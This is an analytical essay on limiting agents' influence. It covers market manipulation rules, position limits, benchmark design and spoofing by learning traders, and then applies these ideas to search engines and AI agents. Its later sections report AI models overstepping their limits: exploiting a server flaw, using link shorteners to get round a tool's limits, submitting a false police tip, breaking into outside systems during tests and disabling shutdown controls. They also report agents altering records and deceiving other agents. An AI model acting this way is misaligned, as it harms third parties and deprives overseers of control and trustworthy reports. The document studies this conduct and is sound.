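The SEC kept the protection for mergers paid entirely in cash with no valuation period, since the company then has little to gain from a higher share price. In other mergers, a company may continue its ordinary buybacks, but usually only up to the lower of the 25% limit and its average daily purchases over the three months before the announcement. The SEC therefore applies the stricter volume limit when the incentive to raise the share price is strong.

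The limits give honest companies some certainty, but they don't define manipulation. The rule is voluntary, and a company that breaks a condition hasn't necessarily manipulated its price. The rule also doesn't protect a company that meets every condition as part of a scheme to evade the law.

### Limiting the outside position

A position limit restricts the contract size h instead of the price movement. In the one-trade model, if a regulator cuts the largest allowed contract from 200,000 shares to 100,000, the agent moves the price by 5 cents instead of 10 and makes $2,500 instead of $10,000. Capping the price movement at 5 cents instead would leave it with $7,500. A position limit also doesn't affect the informed trader, who has no contract. The limit alone doesn't remove the incentive completely, but it lets the designer work out how large μ has to be. If no contract can cover more than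 100,000 shares, an absolute penalty with μ = 100,000 is enough.

*Position limits for cash-settled derivative contracts* (Dutt and Harris, 2005) presents a model that regulators can use to set such limits. It focuses on the positions traders carry into final settlement, when the price determines how much each contract pays. Dutt and Harris recommend limits for markets where surveillance is insufficient.

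The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, set new and amended limits for 25 physical commodities in *Position Limits for Derivatives*. In the month when a contract is due for delivery, a trader may hold contracts on no more than 25% of the estimated supply available for delivery, and sometimes less, according to the law firm Katten's *CFTC adopts new rules on position limits for derivatives*.

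Regulators can enforce these limits without proving intent. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the futures industry's trade association, explains that a trader who exceeds a limit has broken the rule whether or not the trader meant to. In September 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity company $1.5 million for holding more than 2,000 contracts without a valid exemption. A year later, an exchange fined another trader $20,000 for a breach within a single day, although the breach had earned only $6,729. A regulator could apply the same rule to a learning agent without having to establish what the agent was trying to do.

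The rules also cover the case of a hundred small agents that each stay below a limit. A trader generally has to add together all the accounts that it controls or owns at least 10% of, and any accounts it holds that use substantially identical trading strategies. Independent owners whose agents happen to learn the same strategy would still count separately.

Hedgers can get exemptions from the limits, which makes sense in the one-trade model. A farmer who has sold contracts on 100,000 bushels of wheat and has 100,000 bushels in a barn gains nothing by moving the price, because an equal loss on the wheat would cancel any gain on the contracts. The incentive to manipulate depends on the farmer's total exposure to the price, not on the number of contracts. In *Statement of Commissioner Dawn D. Stump Regarding Final Rule*, Stump, a CFTC commissioner, notes that the law requires the limits to deter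 manipulation while preserving enough trading for genuine hedgers.

The main weakness is that the regulator has to identify every contract that depends on the price. The federal limits cover swaps, which are privately negotiated contracts, only if their important terms are identical to those of a listed contract. FIA expects very few swaps to qualify. The industry and CFTC staff also disagree about whether the limits cover certain swaps that pay cash based on the price of a physically delivered contract. Industry groups asked the CFTC for a ruling in December 2022, and FIA reports that the CFTC never acted on the request. A trader could therefore be under the limit and still have a large outside position.

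A single limit may also be too strict in some markets and too loose in others. Zhang calculates that when many traders compete to set the price of an asset, a trader trying to influence a contract will buy or sell roughly their "capacity share" of the asset for each unit of the contract. This share measures how readily the trader buys more of the asset when its price falls, compared with the whole market. The ratio k/(2c) plays a similar role in the one-trade model. Zhang estimates that the largest trader's share ranges from about a tenth to a third across US futures markets. Where the share is a tenth, the contracts can cover about ten times as much of the asset as people trade before manipulation seriously distorts the price.

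### Prices that are harder to move

The remaining option is to settle contracts on a benchmark that responds less to any one person's trades. If buying a share moves the benchmark only a tenth as much as it moves the market price, the contract term in the one-trade model also falls to a tenth of its size, while the informed trader is unaffected.

A poorly designed benchmark can be cheap to move. Suppose a benchmark is the simple average of 100 trades at $50. If a manipulator pays $60 for a single share in one of them, the benchmark rises by 10 cents. The manipulator overpays by $10 and adds $20,000 to the value of a contract on 200,000 shares.

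The economists Duffie and Dworczak propose weighting each trade in a benchmark by its size. In their model, as Hernando-Veciana (2025) describes it in *From Means to Medians*, a manipulator chooses how much to trade at a distorted price, and the cost rises in proportion to that amount. If the benchmark covers V shares and a manipulator overpays by d dollars on a small number v of them, the cost is dv. The benchmark rises by about dv/V, so the contract gains hdv/V, and the manipulation is profitable only if h is larger than V. Weighting by size therefore has the same kind of threshold as the absolute penalty, with V in place of μ.

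Some contracts are well above that threshold. Zhang describes a natural gas benchmark in Houston based on at most 1.4 million units of gas a week, while the contracts tied to it covered more than 75 million units in many delivery months. A trader with 2% of those contracts would have had a position covering more gas than was used to set the benchmark. In 2008 the CFTC fined Energy Transfer Partners $10 million over trades in this market. The company had entered into contracts whose payments depended on the benchmark, then sold large quantities of gas to push the price down.

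Hernando-Veciana finds that the formula that makes a benchmark most expensive to manipulate depends on the manipulator's costs, so weighting by size isn't always the best defence. Suppose a benchmark combines 101 prices that are all $50, and a manipulator wants to raise it by 10 cents. If the cost of moving each price grows with the square of the movement, the cheapest way to raise the average is to raise all 101 prices by 10 cents. The average is safer here than the median (the middle price), because raising the median by 10 cents requires moving only 51 prices and costs about half as much.

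If the manipulator instead pays a fixed amount for each price it changes, however large the change, it can move the average by raising one price by $10.10. It would still have to change 51 prices to move the median, so the median is much safer. When both kinds of cost matter, the best formula is generally an average that leaves out some of the highest and lowest prices.

Hernando-Veciana uses this to explain why traditional markets mostly use averages while blockchain markets mostly use medians. On a blockchain, changing each price requires at least one separate transaction, which has a fixed cost, but traders can make the change itself cheap by briefly borrowing very large sums. Manipulation can cause large losses. In the attack on Mango Markets, a trader spent $10 million to inflate the recorded price of a token, used the token as collateral to borrow and withdraw more than $116 million,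 and then defaulted.

Both Zhang and Hernando-Veciana recommend giving more weight to the prices that are hardest to move, which are not always those with the most trading. But a benchmark must also follow real changes in the market. Zhang proposes a new formula for the VIX, an index of US stock market volatility, that would make the variance caused by manipulation 140 times smaller, but would also make the index only 68.8% as sensitive to real changes in volatility.

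## What useful ability is lost when influence is limited?

Like Zhang's formula for the VIX, a limit on a trader protects against manipulation but reduces usefulness. Part of this loss falls on the trader, and the rest falls on people who rely on the price.

### What an honest trader gives up

In the one-trade model, a trader who has no contract but knows that a share is worth a dollars more than its price makes a profit of aq − cq² by buying q shares. Profit is highest at a/(2c) shares. If a limit makes the trader buy only a fraction f of that amount, the trader keeps 1 − (1 − f)² of the maximum profit. A trader limited to half as many shares loses a quarter of the maximum profit, the same fraction as the manipulator.

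A penalty of μ dollars for every dollar the price moves cuts the trader's purchase to (a − μk)/(2c) shares and reduces its profit by the fraction (μk/a)². To remove the incentive to manipulate the price, μ must be at least the number of shares in the contract. With the earlier k of 0.000001, a trader who knows of a 20-cent gap loses 25% of its profit if μ is just large enough for a contract on 100,000 shares, and all of its profit if the contract is on 200,000 shares.

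In a thinly traded share, much smaller contracts cause the same problem. Suppose k is $0.00001, ten times as large as before, and the trader knows of a 10-cent gap. Removing the incentive created by a contract on 5,000 shares costs the trader 25% of the profit, and removing the incentive created by one on 10,000 shares costs all of it.

These figures treat the penalty as a deduction from the agent's score. If a regulator collected the penalty in cash, the trader in the first example would make $7,500 instead of $10,000, and would pay $5,000 of that $7,500 to the regulator.

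The table shows the share of profit that honest traders lose under the three limits from the earlier comparison (β = 1,000,000, μ = 100,000 and a cap of 5 cents). Each trader knows of a gap of a different size.

| Limit | 5-cent gap | 20-cent gap | $1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the squared movement | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Penalty on the absolute movement | 100% | 25% | 1% |
| Cap of 5 cents | 0% | 25% | 81% |

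Under the absolute penalty, nobody trades on a gap of less than 10 cents, so small errors in the price remain. The cap, by contrast, does the most harm when the price is furthest from the share's true value. Valuing only the contract at the unaffected price would avoid both problems, if the designer could estimate that price.

### Learning not to spoof

A designer can also penalise a recognisable pattern of behaviour instead of the price movement. Byrd (2022) tested this in *Learning Not to Spoof*, using a simulated market. In it, 500 traders placed random orders around their own valuations, 500 traded when the price differed from their valuations, and ten fast traders predicted price changes from the orders waiting on the exchange. Spoofing works on these ten because a pile of buy orders looks like demand.

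Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed buy orders just below the market price, waited for other traders to bid the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders. A neural network learned to recognise this program from sequences of 20 actions, using only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. It misclassified 37 of roughly 520,000 new sequences.

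Byrd then trained a Q-learning agent to maximise its trading profit. The agent could buy immediately, place buy orders below the market price, refresh or cancel those orders, sell its shares, or do nothing. Nobody told it to spoof, but its orders soon resembled those of the spoofing program.

Byrd then used the detector to guide the agent in two ways. One version multiplied the profit from each successful trade by 1 minus the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The other ran the detector before each choice and made suspicious actions less likely. For comparison, a restricted agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, so it had no orders to cancel.

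The table gives average results per simulated day. The last column is the average per fast trader, excluding the fastest, which Byrd reports separately.

| Trader | Detector score | Own profit | Result for each fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule written by hand | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Restricted agent | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Agent with guided choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
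| Agent with guided rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Spoofing rule written by hand | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Unconstrained agent | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |

The restriction cost the agent more than 99% of its profit, while the guidance cost about two thirds. Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

However, guided agents with low detector scores still harmed the fast traders. The fast traders lost 89% less to them than to the unconstrained agent, but each still lost about 50 times as much as it did to the honest rule, and more than half as much as it did to the handwritten spoofing rule. The guided agents may still have spoofed occasionally, or found another tactic with a similar effect, but we can't tell which from the averages. The detector had learned from one handwritten program and ignored the size of orders, and Byrd acknowledges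 that guidance can only prevent behaviour that the detector recognises.

The guided agents also collected very little of the money that the fast traders lost. The nine fast traders lost $84,000 each, or about $756,000 in total, of which the agent made $22,000. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, whom the fast traders had probably been exploiting before, according to Byrd. Outright spoofing also produced this transfer, though some people might welcome it.

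A simple limit on order size would have achieved part of what the detector did. The unconstrained agent made $61,764 with orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares it made $120,997, so a limit at that size would not have reduced its profit, and the fast traders lost less. With orders of 750 shares it made $23,644, about as much as the guided agents, though each fast trader lost about $119,000.

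### Order limits for a language model

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how much order limits reduce a language model's legitimate trading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker, offering both to buy and to sell, in simulated 12-minute sessions. Without limits, it accidentally traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Automatic checks prevented these self-trades but reduced the amount it bought and sold by about 15%.

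Most of that loss was unrelated to the violation. Of the 89 orders that the checks rejected, only 16 would have made the model trade with itself. Another 9 exceeded a cap on total order size, and 63 broke a rule against having orders at more than two prices on the same side.

Adding one sentence about proper conduct to the instructions reduced the number of sessions with violations from 10 to 2, without clearly reducing trading. But the same sentence made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 trade about a fifth less with no clear benefit, since it had rarely traded with itself before.

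### Misjudging one's own impact

So far, the informed trader has known exactly how much its orders cost. In practice, a trader has to estimate that cost, and a mistake can cost more than a limit would. In the one-trade model, a trader who thinks c is twice its true value buys half the best amount and earns 25% less than it could have. A trader who thinks c is half its true value buys twice the best amount and makes nothing, and with any lower estimate it loses money.

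*The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) reports the same asymmetry in a more realistic model, fitted to about 190,000 futures metaorders from Capital Fund Management. In this model, impact is a curved function of recent trading and fades over time. When a forecast concerns the distant future, the best strategy lets impact use up a fixed share of the expected gain: half if impact is linear, and two thirds if it grows with the square root of recent trading.

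A trader who assumes that price impact grows linearly with order size, when it actually grows with the square root, trades too little and makes a smaller profit. If the trader instead assumes a curve flatter than the real one, they underestimate the cost of large orders and can lose money even with accurate forecasts.

Mistakes about how long impact lasts are harder to notice. The best estimate was 0.2 days, but an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten reduced the model's explanatory power by less than 2%. The effect on profit can be enormous. With square-root impact, the trader's profit as a fraction of the best possible profit is approximately

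2r²(1.5 − r), with r = (1 + τ̂/θ)/(1 + τ/θ)

Here τ is the time over which impact fades, τ̂ is the trader's estimate of it, and θ is the time over which the forecast loses its value. Suppose θ is one day and τ is 0.2 days. If the estimate is half the true value, the trader keeps 98% of the best possible profit. If it is four times the true value, the trader makes nothing, and if it is ten times the true value, the trader loses 12.5 times the best possible profit. A trader who overestimates how long its impact lasts buys far too much, because it expects its purchases to still be holding up the price when it sells.

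Hey and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the more cautious values within the range of uncertainty. *Unwinding Stochastic Order Flow* (2023) gives similar advice to dealers deciding how quickly to pass their clients' orders on to the market.

A limit may increase the profit of an agent that underestimates its impact. Without a limit, the trader who thinks c is half its true value makes nothing. Under the squared penalty from the earlier table, it would buy two thirds of the best amount and make 89% of the best possible profit. We should therefore compare a limited agent's profit with what the same agent would actually have earned without the limit, which may be much less than a perfectly informed agent would earn.

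### What a price tells other people

A limit on informed traders also affects people who never trade with them, such as companies that use share prices to guide investment. These prices are useful partly because informed traders move them. *The Multivariate Kyle model* (2018) explains that price impact in Kyle's model arises because market makers try to extract information from orders. If an informed trader's orders had no impact, nobody else would learn anything from those orders.

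We can use Kyle's model to estimate how much information a limit would remove. In the earlier example, the insider's order for 10,000 shares closes half of a £1 gap between the price and the share's true value. Suppose a rule halves the insider's order, regardless of the insider's information, and the market makers know about the rule. Orders are then less informative, so the impact of each share falls by a fifth, to £0.00004. The insider buys 5,000 shares and the price rises by 20p instead of 50p.

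The insider's expected profit falls by 20%, from £5,000 to £4,000, and the noise traders gain the difference. The share of the insider's information that reaches the price falls by 60%, from a half to a fifth. In proportion, the rule therefore harms people who rely on the price more than it harms the insider.

Preventing manipulation, unlike limiting informed trading, makes prices more informative. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which reviews research on spoofing by trading agents, concludes that spoofing makes markets less efficient and prices less informative. A limit that reduced spoofing and informed trading equally could make prices either more or less informative.

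### When smaller influence is the harm

Even when nothing limits their influence, learning agents can make prices less informative by trading too little. This happened in the simulations of collusion that Goldstein described to the European Central Bank's forum and that Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) detail in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In each period, two Q-learning traders find out what an asset is worth and choose one of 15 order sizes. The market also contains noise traders, a market maker, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. Training continued until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods.

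Dou and colleagues compared the results with two benchmarks, one where the traders compete, each doing the best it can given the other's orders, and one where they act as a cartel and maximise their joint profit. With little noise trading, the AI traders' profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or roughly 10% above the competitive level. They did this by reacting too little to what they knew.

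The effect on the price is proportionally larger than the gain in profit. If each share traded moves the price by a fixed amount, which is nearly true in this market, two competing traders move the price two thirds of the way to the asset's true value, while a cartel moves it only halfway. Profits three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level imply that the price moves about 58% of the way to the true value. The remaining gap between the price and the true value is then 25% larger than under competition, while profit is about 9% higher.

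The AI traders learned to trade less in one of two ways, depending on the market. When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news, each trader could tell from the last price whether the other had traded aggressively. If the price had moved too far, both traded aggressively briefly, which cut both their profits. This threat kept their orders small. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the traders' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

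Collusion limits how informative prices can be. Dou and colleagues explain in a 2024 draft that informative prices help colluding traders monitor each other, which strengthens the collusion and makes prices less informative again.

In noisier markets, the traders wrongly learned to avoid large orders. When a trader places a large buy order and noise traders happen to buy at the same time, the price rises too far and the trader loses heavily. It then avoids large orders and never finds out that the loss was bad luck. After a lucky profit, it keeps repeating the order and so corrects its view. Large orders have the most variable results, so the trader is more likely to abandon them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it was weaker when the algorithm gave each new result less weight.

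Brown (2025) argues in a Bloomberg Law column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, that none of this should be called collusion, because the traders have no agreement and no intent. A later experiment supports part of this objection. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market and forced one Q-learning trader in the copy to place a more profitable order for one period. The other trader never reacted, and the forced order increased profit by 23% of what a competing trader earns in a period. A trader that valued only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less.

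Tran and Yu found no punishment in a market without investors who ignore news. Dou and colleagues also found none when there were few such investors, so the two results agree, and Tran and Yu's result doesn't rule out punishment in other markets. The right remedy depends on whether the problem comes from punishment or from biased learning. When Tran and Yu let the traders also learn from what other orders would have earned, the bias disappeared. Better training might therefore fix the problem in cases where a competition lawyer would find no agreement to break up.

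The bias might persist even in a market with many traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can average out mistakes only if they are independent, and agents with similar training may all make the same mistake.

A cap or penalty on price impact wouldn't catch these traders, because they move the price less than competing traders would. It could even make competing traders trade exactly as a cartel does. This would happen if a regulator made two competing traders cut their orders by a quarter while each share still moved the price by the same fixed amount. Each trader would make 12.5% more profit, and the price would move only halfway to the asset's true value.

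## How far do the market results carry over to other AI agents?

Four features make a trader's influence unusually easy to study. It can be measured with a single number, the price. A trader can choose not to trade, which provides a natural baseline. Large firms place thousands of similar orders, so they can average out the noise. Moving the price costs the trader money, even without an added penalty. Online platforms share some of these features. AI agents that work through software and the internet share fewer, although their influence is in one respect easier to measure than a trader's.

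### How far a search engine can steer its users

A search engine influences people through the order of its results. In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a way to put a number on this kind of influence. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in its users' behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

PP = max over a in A of (1/|Q|) Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

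Here Q is a set of users or searches, A is the set of alternatives considered, z₀(q) is the outcome for a user or search q under the current algorithm, and zₐ(q) is the outcome under an alternative a. For one user and one alternative, this is the absolute value of the difference Y(a) − Y(0) from the heating example.

Performative power measures the effect a platform could have, not just the effect it has had, as price impact does for a trader. A platform that has never favoured anyone can therefore still have a lot of performative power. Opposite effects also don't cancel out. Suppose a new layout makes one user in ten click on a result they would have ignored, and another one in ten ignore a result they would have clicked. The average click rate stays the same, but the performative power is at least 0.2.

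In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured part of this power for Google and Bing without controlling the companies' algorithms. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that rearranged search pages. For each search, the extension randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or made both changes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice. Over five months the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, nearly all on Google.

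The top Google result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Swapping it with the third reduced its clicks by more than half. Google displayed a shopping box in 3.2% of cases, and in those cases the researchers could also compare pages with and without the box and the advertisements.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
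|---|---|
| Add the box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and advertisements and move the result down one place | 66% |

The figures in the table are less certain than the others, because they rest on fewer than 1,500 clicks divided among seven arrangements.

A search engine's influence is much easier to detect than a trader's. By the two-standard-error rule, about 50 searches in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 43% to 24%, if the searches were independent. Detecting the impact of an order for 1% of the day's volume takes 400 repetitions. The search experiment is also cheaper, because a trader who places random orders has to pay for their impact, while the extension only had to be tolerable to its users. Even that can be difficult, and the European Commission had to abandon a similar experiment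 on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

Lasting effects are harder to measure, as they are in markets. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that rearranging one search doesn't affect what people do in the next. This is reasonable for small changes nobody notices, but it rules out lasting influence from the start. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that the effect of position is a lower bound on performative power only if users don't affect one another. To show that the power is large, an investigator would have to apply the change to everyone at once. The hundred small trading agents pose the same problem, because an investigator can't infer their combined effect from the effect of one.

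The background to the experiment was a competition case in which the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. An update to the search algorithm had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and given Google's own service prominent boxes. In the one-trade model's terms, the comparison service was an outside position because its value depended on clicks that Google could redirect.

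Google also had less to lose than a trader. A trader who moves the price pays for it immediately, but a search engine that puts a worse result first loses only whatever trust its users eventually withdraw. In the one-trade model, the manipulation grows as the agent's own cost c falls. When c is very low, the penalty is almost the only restraint, so a small error in it matters much more. Suppose c is a hundredth of its earlier value, and the designer sets the absolute penalty 5% too low for a contract on 200,000 shares. The agent still moves the price by 50 cents, whereas at the original cost it moved the price by only 10 cents with no penalty.

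### Penalising changes in taste

A recommendation system can affect what people want as well as what they click on. If it is rewarded for long-term engagement, it has an incentive to make its users' preferences easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then penalised the recommender for moving preferences outside a range they treated as safe, such as one based on how preferences would have changed without its influence. In simulations, the penalised recommenders kept users engaged without manipulating them.

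This is an impact penalty with a no-influence baseline. The penalty and the baseline are both harder to determine than in a market, because prices are public but a designer has to infer users' preferences from their behaviour. Researchers can check the inferred preferences against the true ones in a simulation, but not with real users.

The baseline is also less natural. A fund that doesn't trade leaves the market to others, but a platform has to show its visitors something. In the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used, even random recommendations changed people's tastes.

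A designer can instead compare the agent with an acceptable alternative. *Do no harm* (2024) does this for vehicles, which may start in a position where they cannot avoid breaking a safety rule. The method limits only the harm that the agent causes beyond what a known safe policy would have caused. In simulations of a rover on a road with uncertain grip and of a parking tractor-trailer, it produced safer behaviour than traditional methods. To use it on a recommender, someone would first have to decide which existing recommender counts as safe, and people disagree far more about that than about whether a vehicle has crashed.

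### Agents that act through software

The actions of a language-model agent have no common unit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it had no common scale for adding up the effects of such different actions.

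Researchers therefore tend to count events. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks of the kind a remote assistant might handle. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval or disabling the controls that would shut down a costly training run. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took a forbidden or unnecessary shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

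That average is a poor guide to any particular agent. In the Tokyo records, the square-root law fitted traders with very different strategies about equally well, but in this experiment two of the ten models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts. Those two took a shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight, so a charge based on the average would be far too low for the two and too high for most of the rest. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases, so the average would also change with the choice of tasks.

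Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Caps on an agent could also lead to shortcuts. A fund that reaches a volume limit can wait until the next day, but an agent that can't finish its task by the permitted route may look for another one, as Claude did with the link shorteners. Byrd's trading agent also had a second way to influence the price, through its social media posts.

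In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well one agent can steer another. They told an agent to persuade, deceive or threaten its counterpart, then compared the results with runs without that instruction. When two agents negotiated a meeting time, deception raised the influencing agent's score by 0.28 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and threats gained little on average, because more negotiations ended without a deal. When two agents worked on a research problem together, persuasion made the other agent change direction more often, raising the rate by 21 percentage points. Agents could also sway other agents assigned to check their requests.

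The failed negotiations work somewhat like execution cost, since an agent that pushes too hard loses the deal. Deception usually didn't lose the deal, presumably because the other agent seldom noticed it. If that holds more widely, the natural penalty on influence is weakest for deception, which is the kind of influence people would most want to discourage.

Unlike researchers who study markets, Smith and colleagues could observe the baseline, because they could run the same negotiation a hundred times with an instruction to exert influence and a hundred times without it. However, the comparison shows only what agents can do when told to exert influence, not how often they would do so on their own.

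### Closing a channel

After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This removed a channel of influence instead of penalizing its use.

One of the cases shows how hard it would have been to set a charge. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Submitting a few lines of text in a form is about as small as an action on the internet can be, but the possible harm depends on whether a detective spends time on the tip or the victim's family hears of it. A charge based on the size of the action would not account for either.

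Closing a channel caps the agent's influence through it at zero, so no estimate of that influence is needed. This works however strong the agent's incentive is, provided the channel is really closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

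In another set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unapproved actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time but no longer is.

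In the one-trade model, a cap of zero removes all profit for both the manipulator and the honest trader. For Anthropic, the main loss is probably information, because it now has to test agents without the live web, although customers will use them on it. It can build copies of websites, but a copied police site has no detectives to respond to the agent, just as recorded prices don't react to an agent's orders. Tests on copies may therefore miss some of the behaviour that led to the suspension.

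The response to the earlier incidents disrupted work more visibly. Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### What should carry over

Market results are most likely to carry over to other AI agents when they don't depend on the shape of price impact. One such result is that an outside position creates an incentive to influence the price. A search engine with its own shopping service has a similar incentive, as does a software agent that can finish its task only by breaking a rule. In each case, a supervisor learns more by finding out what the agent gains from its influence than by measuring how large the influence is.

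Supervisors can also test for such incentives outside markets, much as a regulator could retrain a trading agent without its contracts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did something similar by comparing versions of a task where a permitted shortcut was useful with versions where it was useless.

Limits on the size of an agent's influence should also restrict helpful influence along with harmful influence in other settings, as they do in markets. A cap on price impact restrains an informed trader as much as a manipulator, and a cap on how far a search engine may reorder its results would also stop it from demoting a fraudulent shop. Smith and colleagues point out that influence between agents is often desirable, for example when one corrects another's mistake. A penalty on all influence would discourage such corrections.

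Influence is so easy to measure in a market that if a limit fails there because of its units or baseline, it is fair to expect the same failure elsewhere. But markets are also unusually noisy, and the experiments on search pages and negotiations could detect influence with far fewer trials than most traders would need. Where a designer can rerun the same situation with and without the agent's action, a penalty might work better than it does for a trader.

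### Where the comparison breaks down

A trader can't rewrite the record of prices, because the exchange keeps it, but a software agent can sometimes alter records. In case studies on its alignment blog, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. If a designer calculated an impact penalty from records that an agent could alter, the agent could lower the penalty by falsifying them, and it would wrongly appear to have become more careful.

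We also have little reason to expect a formula like the square-root law for other agents' actions. Researchers disagree about why that law holds, but their explanations rely on many anonymous traders whose purchases and sales have to balance. False tips and server commands share no such mechanism, so we can't estimate the effect of one action from the effects of others.

Rare, irreversible harm is the most serious difficulty. A regulator can charge a fund for the average effect of a large sale because other funds have made thousands of similar sales. There is no such average for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and collecting a charge afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

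Even for lesser incidents, the rate depends heavily on which runs we count. In the UK institute's tests, it was about one in five. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like its four break-ins and found only those four, or one in 120 million, but it had deliberately included many transcripts that had nothing to do with security tests. It had missed one of the four in an earlier, narrower search. We can't infer much from either rate about a new model with new tools.

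The larger search found nothing worse than the four incidents. When an event doesn't occur in N independent trials, a standard rule gives about 3/N as the upper limit on its probability, with 95% confidence. For 481 million transcripts, that is one in 160 million. If a company's agents produced a billion similar transcripts a year, the limit would still allow about six such events. The rule also assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that the search would have caught the event. Six false tips a year might be tolerable, but for an irreversible harm the limit would have to be far lower, and lowering it by experience alone would expose the world to the risk many more times.

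The market results have the same gap for extreme cases, because the square-root law is based on ordinary orders and doesn't cover one large enough to cause a crash. Exchanges respond to that kind of influence by halting trading rather than charging for it, which is closer to what Anthropic did than to an impact penalty.
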